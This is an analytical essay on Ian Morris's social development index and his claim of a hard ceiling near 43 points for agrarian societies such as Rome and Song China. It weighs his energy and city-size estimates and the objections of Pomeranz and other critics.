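# Ian Morris's "hard ceiling" on agrarian development and its use as a precedent for AI

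## What Morris measured and how a score is calculated

Ian Morris is a British archaeologist and historian who teaches classics at Stanford University. His book *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010) asks why a handful of countries around the North Atlantic came to dominate the rest of the world in the last two centuries. Some scholars answer that European culture, climate or ancestry determined this long ago. Others think East and West were roughly level until about 1800, when Europeans, by luck, became the first to make real use of coal. Morris thought the two camps were talking past each other because they had no common measure of what they were trying to explain, so he built a numerical index that runs from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE.

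Morris drew the "hard ceiling" claim from that index. He argues that farming societies could not stay above about 43 points, a level that Rome reached two thousand years ago and Song China approached a thousand years later. Only fossil fuels lifted the limit, and by 2000 CE the Western score was about twenty times that level.

Forecasters, including Morris, have since used that break as a precedent for what artificial intelligence might do. That use depends heavily on the number 43. Morris (2010) explained the sources and reasoning behind it in a free e-book, *Social Development*, and Morris (2013) revised and expanded the material as *The Measure of Civilization*.

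### Social development and its four traits

The index measures what Morris calls social development, a society's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. His longer definition covers people's ability to feed, clothe, house and reproduce themselves, explain the world around them, settle disputes within their communities, extend their power over other communities, and defend themselves when others try to do the same. Morris gives a quarter of the index's points to war because his definition includes those last two abilities.

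The score does not measure welfare or moral worth. Rome, which had one of the highest scores before coal, was a slave empire. Morris says that people in Japan today have mastered their environment far more thoroughly than their ancestors had a thousand years ago, but that this implies nothing about whether they are smarter, worthier or happier.

Morris borrowed the design of his index from the United Nations' Human Development Index, which reduces a vague idea to three measurable things (life expectancy, education and income). He wanted the smallest set of traits that would cover his definition, and settled on four. Each trait had to leave evidence over many thousands of years and mean the same thing in any culture, which rules out traits such as the quality of a society's art.

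- Energy capture is all the energy a person uses per day as food, fuel and raw materials, in kilocalories (the "calories" on a food packet). Animal feed counts, and so do firewood, wind, water power and the materials in a house.
- Organization is hard to observe directly, so Morris uses a proxy, the population of the largest city in the region.
- War-making capacity is the destructive power a society can field: numbers of fighters, the range and force of their weapons, their speed, their defences and their supply lines, all boiled down to one number by judgment.
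- Information technology combines the share of people who can read, write and count with the speed and reach of the tools they use to do it.

Morris defends the city proxy, which looks crude, on the grounds that archaeologists and economists have long found a strong, if imperfect, link between the size of a society's largest settlement and the complexity of its organization. He adds that the world's largest city was always an administrative centre from the earliest written records until the twentieth century, so its size reflected what a state could organize.

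Energy is the foundation, and Morris regards the other three traits as ways of using it. When he scored energy alone, the curve kept much the same shape, with a ceiling a little over 30,000 kilocalories per person per day. He keeps the other traits because an energy-only index would miss most of the growth of the twentieth century. Between 1900 and 2000, energy capture per person in the leading Western region rose two and a half times, while the world's largest city quadrupled in size, Western war-making capacity rose fifty-fold by his estimate, and information technology rose nearly eighty-fold.

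### East, West and their cores

Morris defines East and West by descent. After the last Ice Age, people began farming in the hills around the headwaters of the Tigris and Euphrates and, about two thousand years later, between the Yellow and Yangzi rivers in China. He calls every society that grew out of the first region Western, including Sumer, the Egypt of the pharaohs, medieval Baghdad and the United States, and every society that grew out of the second Eastern. This unusually broad use of "Western" suits the question of whether the West's lead is ancient or recent, because answering it requires following both lines back to a time before Greek philosophy or Christianity existed. To keep the work manageable, he leaves out the rest of the world, on the grounds that only East Asia has outscored the West since the Ice Age.

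Morris scores only the core of each half, meaning its most developed region at a given date. An average for the whole West in 1900 would combine industrial England with Mexican peons and Australian ranchers, and would not accurately describe any of them. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz had already warned that comparing a small rich region with a large uneven one produces misleading results, and Morris followed his advice.

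The location of each core changes over time. For most of the last eleven thousand years, the Western core lay at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, somewhere between Iraq, Egypt and Greece. It expanded to include Italy for about five centuries around the Roman peak, shifted to north-west Europe by 1700 and had reached North America by 2000. The Eastern core stayed in the Chinese river valleys until the nineteenth century, then expanded to include Japan. The "Roman" score therefore describes the core rather than the whole Roman Empire. Its energy figure covers Italy, the richest part of the empire, and leaves out the provinces where most of the emperor's subjects lived.

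### The scoring rule

For each trait, the best performer in 2000 CE gets 250 points. Every other society, at any date, gets points in proportion:

trait score = 250 × (the core's figure ÷ the best figure in 2000 CE)

The total score is the sum of the four trait scores. Morris weighted the traits equally because he could find no good reason to favour one. He followed the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who had done the same for the same reason in a 1956 index. Morris adds that even if someone found the right weights for one period, nobody could assume they held across sixteen thousand years, or for both East and West.

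The maximum score for 2000 CE is 1,000 points, which no society reached. The United States was best on three traits, but Tokyo was larger than New York, so the West scored 906.37. The East scored 564.83. Scores can pass 1,000 in later years, and Morris expected both regions to reach at least 5,000 by 2100.

The rule converts measurements into points at a fixed rate. Americans in 2000 used about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, so one energy point is 920 kilocalories. One organization point is 106,800 people in the largest city. That rate implies a population of 26.7 million for Tokyo, the figure Morris gave in a 2013 talk on the index. The e-book prints 26.4 million, apparently a slip.

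Here is Rome in 1 CE, worked through in full.

| Trait | Rome, 1 CE | Best performer, 2000 CE | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | about 31,000 kcal per person per day | United States, 230,000 kcal | 33.78 | 78.0% |
| Organization | city of Rome, 1 million people | Tokyo, 26.7 million people | 9.36 | 21.6% |
| War-making capacity | roughly 1/2,000 of the US level | United States | 0.12 | 0.3% |
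| Information technology | limited literacy, hand-written records | United States | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Total | | | 43.30 | 100% |

(Strict proportion gives 33.70 for energy. Morris prints 33.78 and uses it in the total, and the difference is too small to matter.)

Energy capture supplies 78 percent of Rome's score, and the size of its largest city supplies nearly all the rest. The other two traits, war-making capacity and information technology, together add only 0.16 of a point. The accuracy of Rome's score of 43 therefore depends mainly on two estimates: 31,000 kilocalories of energy capture and a city population of one million.

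### Where the Roman figures come from

No Roman official measured energy use in kilocalories, so Morris starts from the work of Earl Cook, a geoscientist at Texas A&M University, who published rough estimates of energy use per person in *Scientific American* in 1971. Cook covered six stages, from proto-humans to the rich countries of his own day. He put non-food energy at about 2,000 kilocalories a day for hunter-gatherers, 8,000 for early farmers and 20,000 for the advanced farmers of north-west Europe around 1400. With food, that last group used 26,000. Cook gave no sources for these numbers, but world historians have relied on them ever since, and Morris was still citing the article in slides for the Hoover Institution (2023).

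Morris knows this and treats the estimates as a starting point. He takes from them an order of magnitude for a given way of life, then uses more detailed evidence to judge how far a particular core stood above or below it. For Rome he had several kinds of evidence, which do not agree.

Wages are the most direct evidence. The historian Walter Scheidel converted Roman pay into the amount of wheat it would buy. His figures for the cities of Rome and Pompeii range from 12,000 to more than 43,000 kilocalories a day, with an average near 25,000. Scheidel warned against putting much trust in the average, and wages also leave out whatever a family grew or gathered for itself.

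Estimates of the empire's total output, divided by its population, are far lower. Scheidel and Steven Friesen arrived at the equivalent of about 10,700 kilocalories per person per working day. Morris thinks all such estimates are too low, partly because they cover the whole empire. They also start with the food a body needs and add a mark-up for everything else, and no one had proposed a mark-up of more than 75 percent. Cook's numbers imply one of well over 300 percent for an ordinary advanced farming society, most of it firewood and building material that never passed through a market.

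There is also a great deal of archaeological evidence. Researchers have counted animal bones, shipwrecks, coins and inscriptions, measured houses, and traced lead pollution from ancient industry in ice cores and peat bogs. Most of these series rise through the first millennium BCE, peak between 100 BCE and 200 CE, and then fall. One rubbish heap in Rome, Monte Testaccio, contains the remains of 25 million pots that had carried olive oil.

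This is good evidence of whether energy use rose or fell, but poor evidence of how high it was. A count of shipwrecks can support the view that people traded more in 1 CE than in 700 CE, but nobody has a formula that turns shipwrecks into kilocalories. Morris makes that last step with an informed guess, and presents it as one. He "suspects" that the right mark-up for Roman Italy was more like 400 percent, which gives about 6,000 kilocalories of food and feed, 25,000 of everything else, and 31,000 in all. The energy historian Vaclav Smil has proposed a figure no more than a quarter as high, which Morris thinks is impossible to reconcile with the archaeological evidence.

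The estimate of one million inhabitants is better supported. Most historians accept it for the city of Rome from the late first century BCE, though a minority would halve it. But it is a round number, and Morris concedes that Rome could just as easily have had 800,000 people or 1.2 million, which would lower or raise the score by nearly two points.

The evidence for energy use is much better at the two ends of the curve than in the long middle. Official statistics for 2000 are good, and studies of living foragers put fairly tight limits on what people could have used at the end of the Ice Age. Morris doubts that experts will ever agree precisely on energy scores before 1700 in the West or 1900 in the East, and the whole of the supposed ceiling lies in this middle period.

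### Why the other two traits barely register

Scores for war and information are near zero before the twentieth century because Morris scores each trait relative to its level in 2000 CE, and these two traits grew enormously during that century.

For war-making, Morris works backwards from the United States in 2000, which he gives 250 points. He estimates that its destructive capacity was fifty times that of the strongest Western forces of 1900, so 1900 gets 5 points. He calls that ratio "no more than a guesstimate" and thinks a hundred would be about as plausible. He divides by ten again to get 0.5 points for 1800, then by four, for the rise in capacity during the gunpowder age, to get 0.13 for 1500. He judges that the Ottoman armies of the early sixteenth century, with their guns and light cavalry, had at last regained the military power that Julius Caesar had, so he gives Rome 0.12.

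The factors are so large because modern weapons are so powerful. The US Eighth Air Force dropped about 700,000 tons of explosive on Germany in three years of the Second World War. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb with the force of at least 50 million tons. On a scale that includes such a bomb, a legion's power is negligible.

Morris scores information technology in two steps. First, he awards skill points: half a point for each 1 percent of men who can read connected prose or do more advanced mathematics, and less for those with weaker skills. He multiplies the men's total by an estimate of women's skills relative to men's to get the women's total, then adds the two. Universal literacy gives 100 points. Second, he multiplies this sum by a factor for the technology. Electronic media in the America of 2000 get 2.5, which yields the full 250 points. The telegraphs and telephones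 of 1900 get 0.05, because he judges electronic media to be fifty times more capable. Everything before electricity gets 0.01, from the first notations of about 9000 BCE to the newspapers of 1800. Morris gives printing no separate factor because he thinks it mainly made written material cheaper and more plentiful, which already shows up in the number of readers.

These multipliers are also judgments, and Morris set them lower than Moore's law would imply. Under that law, the cost-effectiveness of computing doubles every eighteen months, so the Western score would have shrunk to the smallest measurable amount before he got back to 1970. He thought it absurd to treat the age of the moon landings as having almost no information technology.

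Even so, the 0.01 factor sets a low cap of 1, the score Rome would have received if every man and woman had read fluently and done advanced mathematics. Rome's actual score of 0.04 corresponds to about four skill points out of a hundred. Japan scores 0.30 in 1900, when it had taught perhaps 85 percent of its boys and 25 percent of its girls at least some reading.

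## Rome, Song China and coal: the historical evidence for a ceiling

The evidence for a ceiling comes from the last two thousand years of Morris's index. These are his scores for the two cores at the most important dates.

| Year (CE) | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.30 | 34.20 |
| 100 | 43.30 | 33.44 |
| 700 | 28.47 | 38.91 |
| 1100 | 30.76 | 42.17 |
| 1200 | 31.33 | 42.73 |
| 1400 | 29.65 | 36.45 |
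| 1700 | 40.98 | 45.29 |
| 1800 | 50.63 | 49.78 |
| 1900 | 170.24 | 71.09 |

(Two of the Eastern totals contain slips. The trait scores for 1400 add up to 35.92, and those for 1700 add up to 42.29.)

The West's score reached 43.30 under the Roman Empire and had fallen by a third by 700. The East came within a point of the Roman figure around 1200, under the Song dynasty (960–1279), and then fell as well. In the eighteenth century both cores returned to the same level and kept rising. By 1900 the Western score was almost four times Rome's.

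Rome and Song China stopped developing at nearly the same level, a thousand years apart and at opposite ends of Eurasia. Morris thinks this happened because both had got about as much out of farming as any society could.

### Why farming might have a limit

The historian E. A. Wrigley called economies of this kind organic, because nearly all their energy and materials came from plants and animals. Fields fed people, pasture fed the oxen and horses that did the heavy pulling, and woodland supplied timber and the fuel for cooking, heating and smelting metal. These uses competed for land, since a wood cleared for wheat no longer grew fuel. Wind and water power helped only a little.

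People could put off the limit by working the land harder. Morris cites estimates by Dwight Perkins, an economic historian of China, that farmers in the Yangzi delta were growing 3.5 tons of rice per hectare by 1300, about double the yield of English farms in 1800. But each Chinese farm worker produced only a third as much as an English one. The historian Mark Elvin called this a "high-level equilibrium trap". Chinese farming, industry and transport had become as good as traditional methods allowed, and the first steps towards machines and fossil fuels would have lowered output in the short run, so nobody had a reason to take them.

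Morris accepts the Malthusian point that extra food turned into extra people, but he thinks population growth did not eat up every gain. Better houses, tools and clothes accumulated over thousands of years. He therefore rejects the economist Gregory Clark's claim that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person 100,000 years earlier. Morris's ceiling applies to everything a person uses, and it is far above bare subsistence.

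A limit on energy would explain why growth stopped. Morris explains the subsequent fall in scores by arguing that growth creates its own problems. *How Big Should Historians Think?* (Pomeranz, 2011), a long review of Morris's book, lists several: big, complicated societies are hard to manage, neighbours copy the core's technology and become rivals, people exhaust resources, and long-distance travellers spread epidemics. Morris groups the resulting disasters as five "horsemen of the apocalypse", which PopMatters' *Why the West Rules* lists as migration, state failure, famine, disease and climate change. On this account, a society with room to grow can often solve its problems by innovating, but one at the ceiling eventually declines.

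Nomadic invasion is the clearest example. Morris's chapter in *The Oxford Illustrated History of the World* (2019), which the Substack writer Heller quotes at length in *Growth*, describes how steppe empires grew up alongside farming empires. A steppe chief built his following by extorting wealth from settled societies and using it to buy the loyalty of other chiefs. In 209 BCE a chief named Maodun formed an alliance in what is now Mongolia so large that Morris is willing to call it an empire. Extortion became more profitable as farmers grew richer, so the core's growth helped strengthen its most dangerous enemies.

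### Two peaks and two declines

Between 100 and 700 CE the Western score dropped by 14.83 points. Morris estimates that energy capture fell by about a fifth, from 31,000 to 25,000 kilocalories per person per day, which accounts for 6.54 of those points. The population of the largest city fell from a million to about 125,000, which accounts for another 8.19 points, more than half of the decline. Rome could grow so large because its empire shipped in food from all around the Mediterranean, and when the empire broke up no successor could feed a city that size.

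The sources show the Song rise, but its size is harder to measure. China's population grew from around 50 million in the early tenth century to more than 120 million by 1200. The economic historian Robert Hartwell calculated from tax receipts that the country produced 75,000 to 150,000 tons of iron in 1078. Even the lower figure is roughly two and a half times what England and Wales made in 1640. One specialist, Peter Golas, thought Hartwell's estimate was ten times too high. Another, Donald Wagner, concluded more recently that Hartwell had misread some difficult texts but that his numbers must be about right. Pollution from Song metalworking also reached the Greenland ice, as pollution from Roman silver had a thousand years before.

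Some of that metalworking used coal. The country around Kaifeng, the capital, did not have enough trees to supply the ironmasters with charcoal, so they learned to smelt with coke, a fuel made from coal. By 1050 coal was 30 to 50 percent cheaper than wood for household cooking and heating, and by 1075 Kaifeng had markets that sold only coal. This counts against the simplest version of Morris's claim, that farming societies stall until they find fossil fuels, because Song China stalled after it had found them. It burned coal for heat but had no engine that could turn the heat into work.

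Another problem is that Morris bases the Song score partly on China's lack of an industrial revolution. That is a sensible enough way to fill in a missing number, but it makes the score weak evidence that societies without an industrial breakthrough stall at that level. The iron and the ice cores suggest to him that energy capture was somewhere near the Roman level, or near that of western Europe in 1700. He then rules out anything close to western Europe in 1800, because China did not industrialize. He settles "tentatively" on 30,000 kilocalories for 1100 but says 32,000 would be equally plausible. The higher figure would put the Song at about 44 points, slightly above Rome.

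The decline after 1200 also comes mostly from city size. China suffered a huge loss of population, ruined cities and a collapse of trade in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, but Morris lowers energy capture by only about 5 percent between 1200 and 1400, a figure he calls a very approximate guess. Almost all the rest of the drop comes from the largest city shrinking from a million people to half a million.

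Societies could decline without being near 43 points. China under the Han dynasty peaked at 34.20 in 1 CE and had lost 14 percent of its score by 200. The Song decline was only slightly larger, at about 15 percent. The West's score fell 11 percent from 33.31 in the fourteenth century, the century of the Black Death, and 8 percent from 24.23 after 1300 BCE. Decline was common in agrarian societies, so the falls after Rome and the Song do not show that either society had hit a ceiling. Better evidence for a ceiling is that neither core scored higher than Rome until the eighteenth century.

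### Why the third approach ended differently

According to Morris, both cores were heading for the same trouble again in the seventeenth century, when the climate was cold and wars were frequent, but development kept rising. Pavlidis's *Overview of the Work of Ian Morris* summarizes the two changes that Morris thinks kept it rising.

One was the closing of the steppe, the route that had carried invaders and epidemics across Eurasia. Russia conquered Siberia from the west while China pushed towards it from the east, and together they hemmed in the nomads. The two empires agreed on a border in the 1680s. The Manchu conquest, which took Beijing in 1644 and founded the Qing dynasty, was the last of its kind.

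The other was the Atlantic. Europeans colonized the Americas, transported enslaved Africans there, and built overlapping triangles of trade between the three continents. By 1750 the first consumer culture had appeared around the North Atlantic. Kings in north-western Europe were relatively weak, so merchants there kept more of their money than merchants in Spain or China could. Morris also thinks that expansion across the ocean gave Europeans new practical problems, which required precise instruments and encouraged them to think of nature as a machine.

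Neither change broke the ceiling, and in Morris's account living standards were falling again by 1750. But the changes on the steppe and in the Atlantic had given north-western Europe more time, during which the British worked out how to drive machines with coal. Kaifeng's households had needed coal only for heat. A steam engine turns that heat into motion, so coal could now pump out mines, spin cotton and pull trains, jobs that had always needed muscle, wind or water. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022) describes this as a change in kind, from an organic economy to a "mineral" one, and probably only the second such change in human history after the invention of farming. By 1903 Britain was burning 4.36 tons of coal per person per year, which Morris converts to roughly 40,000 kilocalories per person per day, more than a Roman had used from all sources.

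Pomeranz accepts that coal and steam mattered this much, but doubts Morris's argument about the steppe. Britain, where industry began, had long been fairly safe from nomads, partly because western Europe has little of the pasture they needed. He finds it odd that Morris, who usually likes geographical explanations, does not use this one. The campaigns against the Mongols were also sometimes narrowly decided. If the West's breakthrough depended on them, then luck mattered more than Morris generally allows.

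### Taking the coal out of 1800

Morris's figures allow a direct test of whether coal lifted the West above the ceiling. Morris puts Western energy capture in 1800 at 38,000 kilocalories per person per day, made up of about 7,000 from fossil fuel, 6,000 from food and animal feed, and 25,000 from wood and other plant and animal materials. One energy point is 920 kilocalories, so:

fossil fuel's contribution = 7,000 ÷ 920 = 7.6 points

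Western score without it = 50.63 − 7.6 = 43.0 points

Without coal, then, the West of 1800 scores almost exactly what Rome scored, which is just what Morris's theory predicts.

The 31,000 kilocalories that remain after subtracting coal equal the Roman total, and they divide into 6,000 of food and feed and 25,000 of everything else, as Morris divided the total for Roman Italy. This match deserves little weight. Morris calls the 1800 breakdown a rough estimate, and the Roman one was also a guess. It is not very surprising that one historian's guesses about two similar economies match when he made them with the same comparisons in mind. The subtraction also assumes that everything else would have stayed the same without coal, including London's population of about 900,000.

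Morris's estimate for the West in 1900 is 92,000 kilocalories, of which 41,000 came from fossil fuels. The other 51,000 came from food, wood and other organic sources, and that is far above the supposed agrarian limit of a little over 30,000. Coal probably helped raise this organic total too. By 1900 the Western core reached across the Atlantic, and steamships and railways could bring in timber, cotton and grain from land that had once been too far away.

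But people could also exceed the limit without steam if they had enough land. Morris quotes figures from Vaclav Smil showing that people in eighteenth-century north-western Europe and North America each burned three to six tons of plant fuel a year. By Morris's conversion, that is about 21,700 to 43,400 kilocalories a day, excluding food. The top of that range is well above the Roman total. A farming society's limit per person therefore depends on how many people share the land, and 31,000 kilocalories looks more like a typical figure for a crowded and prosperous core than a fixed property of farming.

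### The East in 1700 and 1800

China and Japan had no steam power in 1800, yet the East scored 49.78 that year, 15 percent above Rome. This is inconsistent with the claim that agrarian societies could not go much beyond 43.

The printed score for 1700, 45.29, would weaken the theory further by putting the East past the ceiling a century earlier. It is probably a misprint for 42.29, the sum of the four traits. Pomeranz notes that the book puts both cores at 43 points in 1771, which would be strange if the East had already reached 45 in 1700. The score for 1800 has no such error.

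Coal seems unlikely to explain the East's score as well. Morris says Eastern homes used "a great deal of coal" for heating and cooking in 1800, but he gives no amount. For the East's score without coal to fall to Rome's 43.30, coal would have to account for about 6,000 kilocalories per person per day, nearly as much as he estimates for coal in the West that year. That seems far too high, since he estimates that Japan got only a little over 500 kilocalories per person per day from coal in 1900, when it was already industrializing. Northern China may well have burned more than Japan, but it seems unlikely to have burned enough to raise the average for the whole Eastern core to 6,000.

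The weak point of this counterexample is the Eastern energy figure of 36,000 kilocalories, another estimate made by elimination. Morris argues that the figure could not have been much higher unless the East had caught up with the West, or much lower unless it had sunk to the level of the Roman Empire, "which seems unlikely". A firm believer in the ceiling might reply that the East should have been at the Roman level. Wage evidence gives that reply some support. In 1738 wages in Beijing and Suzhou bought less than half as much as wages in London, and the economic historian Robert Allen suggests that these Chinese wages were comparable to Roman wages in 301 CE.

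So either Morris's Eastern figure is too high or the ceiling was less rigid than "hard" suggests. His own description of the energy record fits the second explanation better. He writes that people pushed the agrarian ceiling upward between 1600 and 1800, before the explosive growth began. Coal contributed in the West, but in the East most of the increase must have come from farming, crafts and trade. A ceiling that an agrarian society can raise by 15 percent may still be a real constraint, and 15 percent is tiny compared with the growth that followed. But such a ceiling is a range of scores that extends above 43 points.

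### Pomeranz's objections

Morris counts Pomeranz among the leading scholars who think the West pulled ahead only recently, so the two already disagreed on the larger argument. But Pomeranz agrees with Morris that the Roman and Song peaks were not a coincidence. He says that before fossil fuels or electricity, none of the four traits was likely to get much higher than it did. He disputes, however, how much Morris can conclude from this.

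He points out that people can identify a hard ceiling only in hindsight. Rome's score for 100 CE looks like a limit only because the score then fell and the West took some seventeen centuries to regain it. Generalizing from only two cases is also risky.

Pomeranz calls the ceiling on energy capture, the trait that supplies most of the points, "almost tautological", since a society that gets its energy from plants and animals cannot use more than they provide, apart from some wind and water power. The ceiling on city size is a little more informative. Some scholars have claimed that Xi'an or Hangzhou had two million people at its height, twice the usual figure, but Pomeranz cannot imagine a city of five million without mechanized transport and materials such as structural steel.

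For war and information, the ceiling may be partly an effect of Morris's scale, which leaves almost no room for pre-industrial improvement. Doubling the literacy rate would barely change the index, but Pomeranz asks whether it would really have made no difference to how well an empire governed its frontiers or motivated its armies.

Pomeranz's most important objection is that a limit on growth does not imply a collapse. Morris writes that without a breakthrough both Rome and the Song were bound to face crises "within a few generations". Pomeranz replies that a society can stop getting richer and still cope with invaders, epidemics and bad harvests. In his own work he distinguishes between a shortage of resources that makes it hard to raise living standards and an imminent crisis that would sharply lower them. He thinks eighteenth-century China and Europe both faced such a shortage. Every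 society eventually has bad rulers and bad luck, so every plateau will eventually end in decline, whether or not there was a ceiling.

Pavlidis makes a related point with a car, which at 40 miles an hour will probably skid on an icy road but is perfectly safe on a dry one. The index is like the speedometer reading, because a score of 43 doesn't show what conditions a society faces. Morris could fairly answer that he describes those conditions at length in his chapters on nomads, plagues and trade. But then his argument depends on those chapters, and the score adds little to them.

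Pomeranz concludes that the hard ceiling is plausible but "a long way from being demonstrated". That judgment seems about right for the stronger claim, that societies at the ceiling had to break through or collapse. The weaker claim, that organic economies could not have grown into anything like the industrial world, is much safer, and Pomeranz largely accepts it.

Morris maintained his position in the 2019 chapter that Heller reproduces, which covers 1000 BCE to 1350 CE. He concludes that states and other organizations had by then grown as far as farming alone could take them, and he gives the same account of Rome, the Song and British coal.

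Some of the chapter's evidence does not depend on guesses about kilocalories, and it is mixed. The largest city in the world grew from about 30,000 people in 1000 BCE to a million in 175 CE, and no city clearly passed that mark for the rest of the period. But states kept growing. Rome and Han China each had roughly 50 million subjects in 175 CE, while China in 1350 had between 75 and 100 million. The Americas, where people built states with very little contact with the Old World, might have provided a third case, but people there began moving toward farming about two thousand years later. In 175 CE the Mexican city of Teotihuacan had 150,000 people, about a seventh as many as the city of Rome.

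## How far the numbers can be trusted

Morris compares his index to "chainsaw art" and assumes the scores are wrong. He writes that he would probably come up with different numbers if he started again from scratch. He thinks the useful question is whether the errors are big enough to change the overall shape of history.

### Morris's own tests

Morris tested how his results would change if he had consistently favoured one region. He raised every Western score and lowered every Eastern score by 10 percent, then did the opposite, and then repeated both tests with 20 percent.

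Morris's main pattern still holds when the scores are changed by 10 percent. On the original scores, the West led for 92.5 percent of the time since the Ice Age, and the East led from 541 to 1773 CE. The East still leads for seven centuries if the changes favour the West, and the West still leads for 56 percent of the time if they favour the East.

With errors of 20 percent, the pattern disappears. In one version the West is always ahead, and in the other the East is ahead 90 percent of the time. Morris accepts that errors this large would make his whole book wrong, and that errors of 15 percent might, depending on the details.

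Morris concludes that the margin of error in his scores is probably below 10 percent and definitely below 20, because a 20 percent error would lead to absurd results. If the scores are adjusted by that much in the West's favour, Rome in 1 CE is only five points behind industrial Japan in 1900. If they are adjusted in the East's favour, the West catches up only in 1828 and loses its lead again in 2003.

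In a review of *The Measure of Civilization* for EH.Net, the economic historian Eric Jones (2013) admired Morris's candour but thought he was "having his cake and eating it too" when he rejected some results because they clash with the mass of historical evidence. If Morris can use general historical knowledge to overrule the scores, it is unclear how much the scores add to that knowledge.

The argument also proves less than Morris needs. Its absurd results come from raising every score in one region while lowering every score in the other, so they do not show that any single score, such as Rome's, is within 20 percent of the truth.

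Jones adds that errors in a calculation like this may multiply. Morris's Roman energy figure, for example, adds a 400 percent mark-up to 6,000 kilocalories of food and feed to reach 30,000. If the food and feed figure should be 5,000 and the mark-up 300 percent, correcting either one alone lowers the total by a fifth or less, but correcting both lowers it by a third, to 20,000. Errors can also cancel out, and nobody knows which has happened here.

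### Applying the margins to the ceiling

Morris designed these tests to check which region led, and they do not test whether there was a ceiling. Raising all the Western scores by the same percentage raises Rome and eighteenth-century Britain together, so the Western curve still peaks in Roman times and still takes centuries to exceed that peak.

The match between Rome and Song China is more sensitive to error. If the Western scores are 10 percent too low and the Eastern ones 10 percent too high, Rome's score becomes 47.6 and the Song peak 38.5. With the opposite errors, Rome's score is 39.0 and the Song peak is 47.0. Either way the gap is more than 20 percent, which would not suggest that the two societies had hit the same limit.

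The margins also affect whether anyone passed the limit before industrialization. Here is the range around Rome's 43.3:

| Margin | Range | East in 1700 (45.29, or 42.29 if corrected) | East in 1800 (49.78) | West in 1800 (50.63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 39.0 to 47.6 | inside | outside | outside |
| 20 percent | 34.6 to 52.0 | inside | inside | inside |

A 10 percent error in Rome's score is not enough to explain away the East's score in 1800. A 20 percent error would be enough, but it would also allow a ceiling anywhere from 35 to 52, and Morris says errors that large would ruin his argument about East and West.

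The scores for 1800 also have errors. If Rome's score is 10 percent too low and the East's score for 1800 is 10 percent too high, the corrected scores are 47.6 for Rome and 44.8 for the East, which puts the East slightly below Rome. With the opposite errors, the East is 41 percent above Rome. The index is too imprecise to show whether farming societies stopped at the Roman level or went somewhat past it.

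### Objections to the four traits

Pomeranz thinks Morris's index has the wrong name and would call what it measures "power". Frederick the Great's Prussia could have destroyed a Roman legion, but its people were not necessarily better off than Romans. Song China was rich and well administered but still struggled against the steppe nomads. Control over an environment also has to last for some time, and Pomeranz writes that "having a big wrecking ball does not constitute control". The ceiling could still exist if the index were renamed, but it would be a limit on power, and a society that had reached it might still have been improving in other ways.

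Pomeranz also objects that the index mostly measures fuel. Energy capture supplies 75 to 90 percent of the score at most dates before industrialization, even though Morris gives the four traits equal weight. Pomeranz accepts that very large differences in energy use are meaningful, such as the 43-fold gap between the United States and Bangladesh in 2008. Smaller ones can mislead. Canadians used twice as much energy as Japanese people, and North Koreans nearly twice as much as Filipinos, without being twice as able to get things done. The differences around the ceiling are much smaller, with Morris's Western figure for 1800 only 23 percent above his Roman one.

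Morris replies by pointing to his energy-only curve, which reaches its ceiling around 100 CE in the West and around 1100 in the East. This shows that the other three traits did not create the ceiling, but it is poor confirmation because the full index was already mostly energy. In the energy figures, both cores also exceed Rome's 31,000 by 1700, with the West at 32,000 and the East at 33,000.

Thomas Currie makes the same complaint about energy in *Developing Scales of Development* (2014), a mostly favourable review of Morris's 2013 book. He notes that Morris also tried adding the logarithms of the scores, which reduces the influence of the largest trait, and got basically the same pattern. Currie would still have preferred a scoring method that avoided the imbalance from the start.

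The choice of 2000 CE as the base year causes a related problem. Pomeranz points out that the energy gap between West and East in 1800, only 6 percent, is worth a little over two points. That is more than four times what the West gets for all its military progress from 3000 BCE to 1800 CE, including chariots, iron weapons and Napoleon's artillery. Morris tested the effect of doubling the information scores for the centuries when printing spread, and the information graph hardly changed, but this insensitivity is what Pomeranz objects to.

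Pomeranz recommends separate indexes for shorter periods, and Morris's trait scores are enough to make a rough one. The right-hand column below uses Morris's rule but gives 250 points to the best performer in 1800 instead of the best performer in the year 2000.

| Core and date | Morris's score | Score with 1800 as the base year |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, 1 CE | 43.30 | 526 |
| Song China, 1200 | 42.73 | 507 |
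| West, 1700 | 40.98 | 643 |
| East, 1700 | 42.29 (corrected) | 517 |
| West, 1800 | 50.63 | 955 |
| East, 1800 | 49.78 | 659 |

With the base year changed, Rome and the Song still match closely, which supports Morris. But the West of 1700, which is 5 percent below Rome on his scale, is now 22 percent above it. The difference comes from guns and reading, since Morris estimates that Western war-making capacity had nearly tripled since Roman times and information technology had more than tripled, all before the steam engine. Those estimates are rough, and equal weights are no easier to justify here than in the original. Still, the claim that no core passed Rome before the eighteenth century depends on choosing a base year that makes these gains barely affect the scores.

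Finally, Pomeranz does not see why the size of the largest city should be a better trait to measure than the share of people who live in towns. The largest city hardly grew between the first century and 1800, and may have shrunk, but the urban share clearly rose in both East and West. Morris's general answer to such proposals is that any plausible set of traits would produce much the same result. He also cites the economist Angus Maddison's view that the Roman Empire was about as urbanized as western Europe around 1700. If that is right, Rome's early peak would at least show up in the urban share too.

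Currie thinks the city populations are probably the most objective part of the index, and finds that they show roughly the same shifts in the lead between East and West as the full score. They also provide some of Morris's best evidence for a limit. In 1800 the largest city had 1.1 million people, only about a tenth more than ancient Rome, but by 1900 London had 6.6 million. Since the share of people living in cities kept rising, this looks like a limit on how many people one city could feed and supply, rather than on urbanization in general.

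### Rival figures for Rome

The ceiling depends more on Rome's energy figure than on any other number. Changing that figure by 4,000 kilocalories changes Rome's total score by about 10 percent. Morris discusses several lower figures, and the table shows how each would change Rome's score if everything else stayed the same.

| Basis for the energy figure | Kilocalories per person per day | Rome's total score |
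|---|---|---|
| Morris's estimate | 31,000 | 43.3 |
| Roman Italy equal to western Europe in 1500 | 27,000 | 38.9 |
| Morris's test with a lower Roman figure | 25,500 | 37.2 |
| Average of Scheidel's Roman wages | 25,000 | 36.7 |
| Maddison's income estimate for Italy | about 12,700 | 23.3 |
| Top of Smil's range | 7,700 | 17.9 |

The second row comes from Maddison's figures for income per person, in which the Roman Empire most resembles north-western Europe around 1500. The wage and income rows leave out most fuel and building material, so they understate total energy. But Morris's complaint that income estimates cover the whole empire does not apply to Maddison's figure in the table, which is for Italy alone and is still less than half of Morris's.

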